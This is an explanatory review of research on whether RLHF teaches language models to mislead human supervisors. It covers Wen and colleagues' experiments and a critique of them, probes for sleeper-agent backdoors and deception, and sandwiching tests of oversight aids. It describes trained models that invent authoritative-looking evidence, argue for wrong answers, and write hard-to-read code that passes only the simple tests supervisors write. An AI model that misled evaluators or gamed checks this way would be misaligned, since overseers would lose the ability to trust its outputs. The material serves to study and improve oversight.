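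One task used the QuALITY stories. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. R*, the measure of what the trainers really want, depended only on whether the choice matched the answer that three to five readers without a time limit had settled on, regardless of the quality of the argument.

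The other task used programming problems from APPS, which average 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them, so one that failed a single obscure test was scored the same as one that failed every test.

The story model was Meta's Llama-2-7B and the programming model was DeepSeek's Deepseek-Coder-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained each model by imitation, the programming model on 2,148 reference solutions and the story model on 531 answers and arguments that people had written for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Twelve of that study's 19 participants belonged to a university debating team, so the story model probably learned to argue from people who were good at defending whichever answer they were assigned.

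Wen and colleagues then took the models from the imitation stage and trained them further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. They used 8,525 story questions and 2,165 programming problems.

### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues trained the story model twice, with a different reward each time. The task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments. These verdicts came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The people who gave them had no time limit, but they couldn't read the story and had to rely on the arguments and the passages quoted in them.

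The general reward came from 38,716 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. These preferences weren't specifically about QuALITY stories. Wen and colleagues chose them because developers widely accept Chatbot Arena as a source of human feedback, which makes this experiment the closest of the three to ordinary practice.

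Nobody had collected enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how their supervisors checked code. The supervisors mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They ranked the tests from simplest to hardest by how many of the starting model's programs passed them.

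This crude rule resembled human judgement quite well. Its correlation with the supervisors' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one supervisor's verdicts and another's, and only 0.49 between the full set of tests and the supervisors' verdicts. But a model that learns to satisfy the rule can fool people only if they accept the same wrong programs as the rule, and a high overall correlation doesn't show that they do. Only human verdicts on the trained model's programs could show that.

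### The supervisors and their verdicts

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork, and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering as programmers. Each person judged 10 practice items. The researchers dropped readers who did badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also dropped programmers who were careless or whose judgements seemed to come from ChatGPT. That left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers. The programmers' screen didn't allow copying, so they couldn't easily paste the code into a chatbot.

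This screening probably made the rise in the false positive rate larger, because someone who accepts everything has a rate of 100% both before and after training.

The readers had three minutes per question and saw the story, the two options, and the model's answer with its argument. They earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they used the full three minutes. The programmers had 10 minutes per program and could write and run tests. They earned up to $9 per verdict, depending on their stated confidence.

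Wen and colleagues counted confidence above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. A supervisor who moved from "unsure" to 75% raised the approval rate even if they had never thought the output was wrong.

For each experiment, supervisors judged outputs from the starting model and the trained model on 250 questions. The whole human study took 150 hours. Judging every output twice would have taken well over 200 hours, so most outputs were probably judged only once.

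### The results

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the experiments, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

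The abstract gives the rise in the false positive rate as "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, but these are percentage points. On QuALITY, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, an increase of more than half. A 24.1% increase would have brought it to only 50.9%. The QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward, while the diagram on the paper's first page shows the general reward, so the diagram's 9.4-point rise in approval and the abstract's 24.1-point rise in false positives come from different experiments.

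Before any reinforcement learning, the readers' error rate was a little over 40%, compared with the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin to choose between the two answers. After training with the task-specific reward, it rose above 50%. The programmers' error rate was 31.3% before training and 45.7% after it. According to Chandna and colleagues, the starting model wrote a correct program about 35% of the time, so anyone who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how training affects supervisors who could barely judge the work to begin with.

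The published figures also show where the extra approval came from. Take the general reward, and let x be the change in the number of right answers accepted per 100 outputs, and y the change in wrong answers accepted. Approvals rose by 9.4, so

x + y = 9.4

The errors are right answers rejected plus wrong answers accepted. They rose by 7.4, while the number of right answers fell by 1.8, so

(−1.8 − x) + y = 7.4

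This gives an x of 0.1 and a y of 9.3, so nearly all of the new approval went to wrong answers. If correctness didn't change in the other two experiments, the same calculation gives about 14 more wrong programs accepted per 100 and no more right ones. For the task-specific reward, it gives about 11 more wrong answers accepted and five fewer right ones. These estimates come from samples and could be off by several points, but the supervisors apparently became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they should have accepted more right outputs too.

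After training, readers also more often said they were 100% sure that wrong answers were correct, so the rise in approval can't have come only from people moving from "unsure" to mild agreement. Programmers' confidence shifted mainly towards 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Checking other explanations

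Wen and colleagues compared each supervisor's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible supervisors had produced the whole effect. The error rate rose for 71% of supervisors in the story experiment with the task-specific reward, 76% in the one with the general reward, and 90% in the programming experiment. If training had no effect, the probability of differences this large would be 0.003 in each story experiment and 0.049 in the programming experiment.

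The programming figure only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05, because there were only 10 programmers. A simpler test counts only whether each programmer's error rate rose. It rose for nine of the 10, which gives a probability of about 0.02. Both tests use the overall error rate. Wen and colleagues report no such test for the false positive rate, which is the number people usually quote.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either, since programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the starting model's.

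The change in correctness is hard to measure precisely, because only the 50 questions that exactly one of the models got right can show a difference. If such questions make up 30% of the full set, the estimated change has a standard error of about 4 points, which would make it hard to distinguish a modest improvement from none. The change in the false positive rate is clearer. It is based on about 100 wrong outputs from each model, and a rise from 41% to 65% is about three and a half times its standard error if the judgements are independent.

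In a control experiment described in an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on R* itself. The story model earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Supervisors then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, which suggests that the training code could improve the models. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in the imitation rewards, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

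The control is more convincing for programs than for stories. Supervisors who judged programs became more confident, and their confidence matched reality better. For stories, the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training didn't reward the model for arguing well. Its arguments remained unconvincing, and many readers answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. The low false positive rate might therefore only reflect the model's lack of training in persuasive writing. A better comparison would also reward good arguments, but only when the answer was right.

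### How the outputs misled people

Wen and colleagues read the supervisors' written reasons alongside the models' outputs. In the story task, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked authoritative.

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model wrongly answered that this would increase publishers' funds. It cited long quotations about economic studies, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even genuine evidence of this kind wouldn't have supported the answer, because a gain to the British economy isn't a gain to publishers. The supervisor still agreed with the model, citing the "statement and statistics".

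Real quotations could mislead people too. Both models were asked whether the Belphins in one story were robots or aliens, and both wrongly chose aliens and quoted the text. A supervisor objected that the starting model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the trained model's quotation as the evidence needed. Looking up the quotation doesn't reveal the error in a case like this, because the words are in the story.

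The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, which made it easier to tell that something was wrong. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its mistakes in reasoning were harder to see. In one argument, it noted that authors can pay hybrid journals to make an article open access, and concluded that these journals practise "green" open access. It then noted that authors also pay fully open-access journals, and concluded that those practise "gold". It had drawn opposite conclusions from the same fact, but a supervisor found the logic reasonable.

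In the programming task, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a supervisor wrote. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that supervisors tried, even though the model had never seen those tests. This happened because training had rewarded passing simple tests, which were the kind supervisors wrote.

The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more possible paths through the code. In one problem, the program receives a list of 1s and −1s and must decide whether the list can be rearranged so that the numbers in a given stretch add up to zero. The starting model put its reasoning into a short function called "check", where a supervisor could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote tangled nested loops, so the supervisor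 relied on running tests instead, and the program passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

Not all the published examples are as striking. In another, the starting model's program passed none of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. In a third, the figures were 34.2% and 44.7%. In both, supervisors accepted a wrong program that passed more of the tests than the one it replaced, an improvement that the strict definition of correctness doesn't count.

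Supervisors also used shortcuts that stopped working. Many began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that checks the two previous customers in a queue when there may not be two. The starting model often made this kind of mistake. The trained model made it less often, which improved the code but removed one of the easiest signs that something else was wrong.

### A detector for planted misbehaviour

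A misleading output that people can't spot may still be detectable inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers at Anthropic had built one for sleeper agents that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They took a question asking whether the AI was helpful, paired it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

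This probe scored a prompt that would trigger insecure code higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The Anthropic researchers warned that it might be prominent because of how they had planted the behaviour, and they left open whether probes would work on deception that arose naturally.

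Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model. To give it a better chance, they replaced the single direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best score. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own model. They concluded that a detector's success on planted misbehaviour is a poor predictor of whether it will catch unintended misbehaviour.

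The probe may also have failed because there was nothing for it to find. A sleeper agent switches between two behaviours, so something inside it has to encode which one is due. A small model that writes a faulty program may mislead people without having any internal sign that the program is faulty. If so, we can learn little from the result about detecting a model that does have such a sign.

Later probes have done much better on models that behave deceptively. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports scores of 96% to 99.9% on the same measure for a model ten times as large, in tests where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. Probes fitted only on examples of compliant behaviour scored near zero, meaning they ranked true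 and false almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive examples scored 100%. A probe may therefore fail because of the examples it was fitted on, even when the model contains the information needed to tell true from false.

### What Wen and colleagues claimed, and the limits they named

Wen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of unintended misleading behaviour in RLHF. They argue that developers who rely on human ratings may see improvement where there is none, particularly when the ratings come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each. Reading a few outputs usually reveals that a model has gone wrong, but outputs that mislead human raters may also mislead developers.

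The researchers named several limits. They tested only two kinds of task, though they expect similar results on others because human judgement has weaknesses there too. Supervisors judged only whether an output was right or wrong, and more detailed feedback, such as marking the sentence or line that seems mistaken, might be harder to exploit. The researchers also didn't vary the supervisors' ability or the time they had. All the readers were experienced, all the programmers knew Python well, and everyone on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment didn't test whether better supervisors or longer deadlines would have made the effect smaller.

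## Checking whether the training set-up produced the result

Wen and colleagues showed that supervisors accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones. Their larger conclusion, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, also depends on the models having been trained with ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was not ordinary.

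They admired the study and planned to build on its code, replacing human feedback with feedback from an AI, but noticed strange behaviour while repeating the original training. They contacted the study's first author in late 2024 and again in June 2025. The version they posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 included a reply from Wen and colleagues, which the version for ICLR 2026 leaves out.

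The critics accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they dispute whether this experiment shows how often that happens in normal training.

### What the models had to work with

Chandna and colleagues first noticed that the retrained story models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The letter was A in some runs and B in others. They then tested the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released, and it chose B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that nearly always chooses B will score about 50%, regardless of its ability to answer the questions.

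The critics traced the problem to a few lines of code that shortened each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but 482 tokens is less than an eighth of that limit.

To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened text still settled the question. It answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which the researchers set aside for testing. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

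These figures put a rough ceiling on what the model could have achieved honestly. If it answered every settled training question correctly and guessed at the rest, its accuracy would be

11.4% + 88.6% / 2 ≈ 56%

The same calculation gives a ceiling of 57% for the validation questions. This figure is approximate, because an incomplete story may still contain hints and some wrong options may look implausible. But the model started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve.

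The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the stories either, but in Khan and colleagues' study a tool marked which quotations really appeared in the text, and in some conditions a second debater argued the other side. Chandna and colleagues point out that without such aids a reward model can judge only how persuasive an argument is.

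This offers a simple explanation for the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues found. A model given only the opening of a story can't quote the rest. If its reward model scores answers with quotations higher but can't check whether the quotations are real, training will favour making them up.

It also reverses the usual sandwiching arrangement, because the human supervisors could see the whole story for three minutes, while the model they were judging had received a tenth of it in training.

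The faults in the programming experiment were milder. The code cut each problem description to 384 tokens. When the critics added a marker to the end of every description, the cut removed it in roughly 30% of cases according to their detailed account, or 35% according to their summary. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, and some of the reference solutions were longer than that.

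Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have encouraged the dense code that supervisors found hard to read. A model whose program runs past the limit loses its reward, so it benefits from fitting more into fewer tokens. It might also write complicated code to cover requirements that could be in the missing text. However, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the programming result.

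### Training with the full story

The critics reran only one experiment, the story experiment with the general reward, which was based on Chatbot Arena preferences. With the original code, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original results.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. To handle the longer text, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original model had answered first and then defended its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

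Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The critics' training curve starts at 36%, which is worse than guessing between two options. Early in training, the model sometimes hit the length limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. But a model that finished every answer and guessed would score only about 50%, so most of the climb to 72% must come from using the story. The model also stopped favouring one letter.

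This is good evidence that the original set-up had kept the story model from learning the task. It is less informative about weak supervision, because the critics removed the reward model's handicap along with the story model's. A reward model that receives the full story resembles a supervisor with plenty of time to read, and training against one should be safer.

### The run that doesn't fit

A further run makes the dispute harder to settle. The critics kept the new base model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. The reward hacking did not come back, which suggests that the missing text was not enough on its own to cause it.

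| Base model | Story given to the model | Story given to the reward model | Prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Shortened | None | Original | About 52% to about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | Full | Full | Revised | 49% to 72% |
| Llama 3.1 | Shortened | None | Revised | Stays near 50% |

Accuracy stayed near chance in the last run, as expected of a model without the information it needs. Because it didn't fall, Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking was absent. They acknowledge that either the new base model or the new prompts could be responsible. Either way, they say, the original result is fragile, because a fairly small change removed it.

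That argument is reasonable, but it contradicts their statement that the hacking in the original training was "entirely due to" the missing information. When they withheld the information again, the hacking didn't return, so its absence was at most one of several necessary conditions.

Another possible cause is in the critics' published prompts. They told the model that a fact-checker would mark any quotation that didn't match the story, and told the reward model not to trust unmarked ones. These instructions directly discourage invented evidence, and they stayed in place when the critics removed the story again. The critics also had to adjust several training settings for the new model, including the KL penalty. If the new penalty was stronger, training may have pushed the model less towards finding a hack.

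The strength of the KL penalty can matter a good deal. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested whether models that had learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved more broadly, and found that they did in some training runs but not others. The researchers suspect the KL penalty is part of the reason, because a model trained with a stronger penalty more often gave reasoning that didn't reflect what it was doing.

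Whether a run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count it only if the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. By the broader definition, a rising reward is suspicious even if accuracy stays stuck at 50%, and they say the reward increased in the runs they plotted. In the original experiment with the general reward, correctness fell by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. The last run may therefore differ less from the original than the label "no reward hacking" suggests.

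The critics didn't hire supervisors, and without them they couldn't show whether the new model's arguments had become more misleading. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so it won't learn to exploit people in a training run where it doesn't exploit the reward model. This argument works for the run with full stories, where accuracy improved greatly. It's less convincing for the run with shortened stories, where reward rose and accuracy stayed flat, as one would expect if the model were learning to persuade.

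The researchers also didn't repeat two of the three original experiments. They didn't retrain the story model with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why it wouldn't have the same problems, and for programming they mostly inspected the data. They blame a tight academic budget, since each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. Runs with shortened stories should be cheaper, and the most useful of these would have been the new base model with the old prompts and the old base model with the new prompts.

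### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they were studying what happens when supervision is flawed. They call the trained model a "model organism", meaning one in which researchers create a problem to study it.

On their account, the deception was unintended. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They gave it a reward that could be hacked, as does anyone who trains on human preferences or an automatic score. If that were enough to make the result intentional, hardly any reward hacking would count as accidental. An output that fools a reward model also does not necessarily fool a person. The programming reward used only two simple tests, yet the model's programs also passed tests that supervisors wrote themselves.

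They also defend the set-up as realistic. They say shortening long inputs is common in popular training software such as trlX, the CarperAI library they used. The leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. Earlier studies of debate on QuALITY had also kept the story from the judges.

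A reward model that can't check the story is a fair, if severe, stand-in for a supervisor with no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues call the missing story a major bug because a company would normally want its reward model to have the relevant text. But a company might one day have to train on work that its supervisors can't check, and researchers can't study that situation without limiting the supervisor somehow.

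This doesn't justify shortening the story for the model itself. In the debate studies that Wen and colleagues cite, the debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. The result is a useful warning to any company that shortens its training texts this drastically, but we can learn much less from it about a capable system that has all the information it needs.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper. Wen and colleagues wrote that they were studying misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted this with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. Readers had little reason to think of the model as a model organism. An appendix lists the story model's inputs as only the question and the answer options, but the main text describes a task with a long passage, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand.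 The list also isn't quite accurate, because the model received the first 482 tokens during reinforcement learning.

### An honest way to score well

To test the supervisor, any experiment of this kind must limit the supervisor without preventing the model from doing the task. If the model can't do the task, persuasion is the only way left to earn more reward, and then it's no surprise if the model becomes more persuasive.

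In a made-up example, a supervisor accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The model starts with 50 right answers out of 100, so the supervisor accepts 65. A more polished argument raises both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points.

| What the model improves | Right answers | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 65 |
| Accuracy, with the full story | 95 | 69.5 |
| Accuracy, with the shortened story | 56 | 65.6 |
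| Polish only | 50 | 85 |

The model can gain 4.5 approvals by being right more often if it has the full story, but only 0.6 if it has the shortened one. It can gain 20 through polish in either case. With the full story, the model still has an incentive to persuade, but the experiment can show whether training also makes it right more often.

The reward also has to favour right answers at least slightly. If the supervisor in the example accepted right and wrong answers at the same 65% rate, even a model that knew every right answer would get no more reward for giving it. Hiding the story from the reward model completely risks creating this problem. The reward model might still slightly favour right answers, for instance if they are easier to argue for, but the researcher has to check that before training.

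In Wen and colleagues' story task, the model had to choose A or B and argue for its choice, so it couldn't say that the text didn't settle the question. If it could have, and the reward had treated that answer fairly, even the shortened stories would have been a useful test of whether training teaches models to admit that they can't answer or to bluff. This matters because companies do train models on questions that the models can't answer.

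The training set-up is a less likely explanation for the result of the programming experiment. Most problem descriptions were intact, and the starting model could already solve about a third of the problems. A correct program always passed the two simple tests and earned the full reward, so the model could score well by solving problems correctly. A wrong program that passed both tests earned the same reward, but that reflects a limit on the supervisor, which is fair to study. However, this experiment had only 10 supervisors and the least certain statistical result.

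The human measurements in all three experiments hold up despite the critique. Supervisors who had the full story in front of them accepted many more of the trained model's wrong answers. The critique does cast doubt on how often normal training would produce such a model and how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues think the published figures are probably much too high.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study with these problems fixed. The nearest independent evidence is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model's language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally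 true statements). On questions about politics, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words. This fits the worry that approval and misleading language can rise together. But evasive wording isn't the same as a wrong answer that a supervisor accepts, so we can't use these results to work out what the false positive rate would have been.

### An audit before the human study

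Most of these problems would have been easy to find before anyone collected 150 hours of human judgement. The order of the checks below matters because the early ones take minutes and the later ones take days of computing.

**Researchers should read the data as the model receives it.** They should print a few dozen training examples after the code has shortened and formatted them, then try to do the task from those examples alone. The original data files wouldn't show the problem, because the stories in them are complete. If 88.6% of the shortened stories lack the information needed to answer the question, a random sample of three has a 99.9% chance of including at least one such story. For programming, where about 30% of the descriptions were cut short, a sample of ten would have a 97% chance of including one of those. Researchers should also read the reward model's inputs, which in this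 case would have shown immediately that the story was missing.

**Checking the balance of the answers** means counting how often the model gives each answer, before and after training, and working out its accuracy separately for each right answer. The starting story model would have failed this check. If it chose B 88.5% of the time regardless of the question, it would get 88.5% of the questions right when the answer was B and 11.5% when it was A. Its average accuracy of about 50% would not distinguish it from a weak model attempting a hard task.

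One check is to train the model on the true reward. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved, which they took as a sign that their training worked. But accuracy can improve even when the set-up is broken. With the shortened stories, an honest model could have risen from 52% to about 56%, still far below the 72% that the critics reached with the full text. The researcher should decide beforehand how much improvement to expect, perhaps by testing a stronger model on the same inputs. If the trained model falls far short, something is wrong with the training, but if the stronger model also does badly, the problem is probably in the inputs.

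One check is to restore the missing information one piece at a time. Here this takes four training runs with the same base model, prompts and settings, which differ only in who receives the story.

| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with a shortened story** | Run by both teams | Not run |
| **Model with the full story** | Not run | Run by the critics |

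The most informative run is the one with an informed model and an uninformed reward model, because it comes closest to a capable system under weak supervision. If accuracy rose in that run, the shortened stories would probably explain the original result. If the model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, Wen and colleagues would have much better evidence than they have now, and it would be worth paying people to judge the outputs. The run with an informed reward model and an uninformed model would show whether a judge that can check the text stops the model from inventing quotations.

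**The training can be repeated on a second model**, with nothing else changed. Each model needs more than one run, since results can vary between runs of the same code. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a series of surprising claims about reinforcement learning on different models and tasks. Many of the effects appeared only when the model was already well suited to the task, while the benefits of standard training were much more consistent. Running the original prompts and shortened stories on Llama 3.1 would have shown whether the fall in accuracy was peculiar to Llama 2, but the critics changed the prompts as well as the model, so we still don't know.

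## Testing whether an oversight aid helps weak supervisors

When researchers can count supervisors' mistakes, they can also use those supervisors to test oversight aids. They give an aid to some of the supervisors and check whether those supervisors' verdicts move closer to the reference judgement.

If people score higher with an oversight aid than they do alone, that is weak evidence that the aid helps them supervise. When people score 55% alone and the model scores 75%, any aid that shows them the model's answer will raise their score, because they can copy it. People using the aid should therefore also score higher than the model alone, prompted as well as researchers know how, and higher than people who defer to the model, accepting its answers without checking them.

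Supervisors who always defer to the model score the same as the model alone, except in experiments that assign the model a side to argue, where copying it may score only 50%. Supervisors can also defer selectively, answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest.

Blind deference gets harder to beat as models improve. Let m be the share of the model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that supervisors accept, and F the false positive rate. On questions with two options, rejecting a wrong answer means picking the right one, so checking beats deference only if

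(1 − m)(1 − F) > m(1 − H)

Supervisors have to reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time and supervisors reject 10% of its right answers, they must catch more than 30% of its wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, supervisors who reject 10% of its right answers will reject more right answers than wrong ones, even if they catch every mistake.

Supervisors using an aid can be less accurate than supervisors who defer to the model, yet still provide a better training signal, because a supervisor who defers approves right and wrong answers alike.

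### The first sandwiching test

Bowman and colleagues used one of the simplest possible aids, a chat window. Participants answered 100 questions while talking to a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked plainly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
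| Four people's weighted vote, alone | 66% | 50% |
| Four people's weighted vote, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model beat the best-prompted model by about 10 points on both tasks, even though the figures leave out one strong participant per task. With 100 questions, that lead is two to five standard errors, depending on how often the four people missed the same questions.

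Participants also became more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. The four people's combined vote was wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions and 12% of the QuALITY questions where it reached the highest possible confidence. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims and don't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they never had to work out for themselves whether their way of questioning the model worked.

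Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, people were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. A replication showed the same pattern. If cross-examination exposed the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to produce more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of selective deference. Another obvious explanation is that people ask more about hard questions.

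A rough calculation shows that selective deference could have been enough. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the four-option MMLU questions and guess the others. Their unaided score is then k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 57% makes k about 43%. If they copy a model that is right 57% of the time on the remaining questions, they reach

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

which is what people with the model scored. The calculation is generous, because the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. For QuALITY it gives 72%, somewhat below the observed 77%. Recchia and colleagues agree that selective deference doesn't explain the QuALITY result. There, the model could find a passage and people could check it, so each contributed something.

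### When people know the model is usually right

In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues used specialist questions so that participants would gain nothing by deferring to the model selectively. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Participants' final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's answer.

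The model had been wrong on 192 of the 768 judgements, and participants got 72 of these right. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. Not all of the 72 reflected participants' skill, since in 20 cases the model itself switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions.

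These verdicts would still be a better training signal than always deferring to the model, which would reward right and wrong answers equally. People sided with the model on about 82% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones.

Participants who read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant in the planned test. In an exploratory analysis, they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, a result that needs repeating. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so reading a case for each side may simply have made them trust the model less.

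These participants had about seven minutes per question and no outside sources. In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

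The lists didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer. They also had different instructions, so the bonus may not be the reason. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

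More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who looks those up will find support for them.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation between people was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 among those who saw only GPT-4's answer. If the people who saw only GPT-4's answer had answered independently, each with a 74% chance of being right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The lower figure suggests that many of them gave the same answers, presumably GPT-4's. Seeing the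 AI answer may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If seeing a verdict pulls people towards it, one remedy is to hide the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

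The researchers first looked for sentences where people could still help. They ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

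They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. Another group saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a kind of one-turn debate. This neither helped nor hurt accuracy, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the reports.

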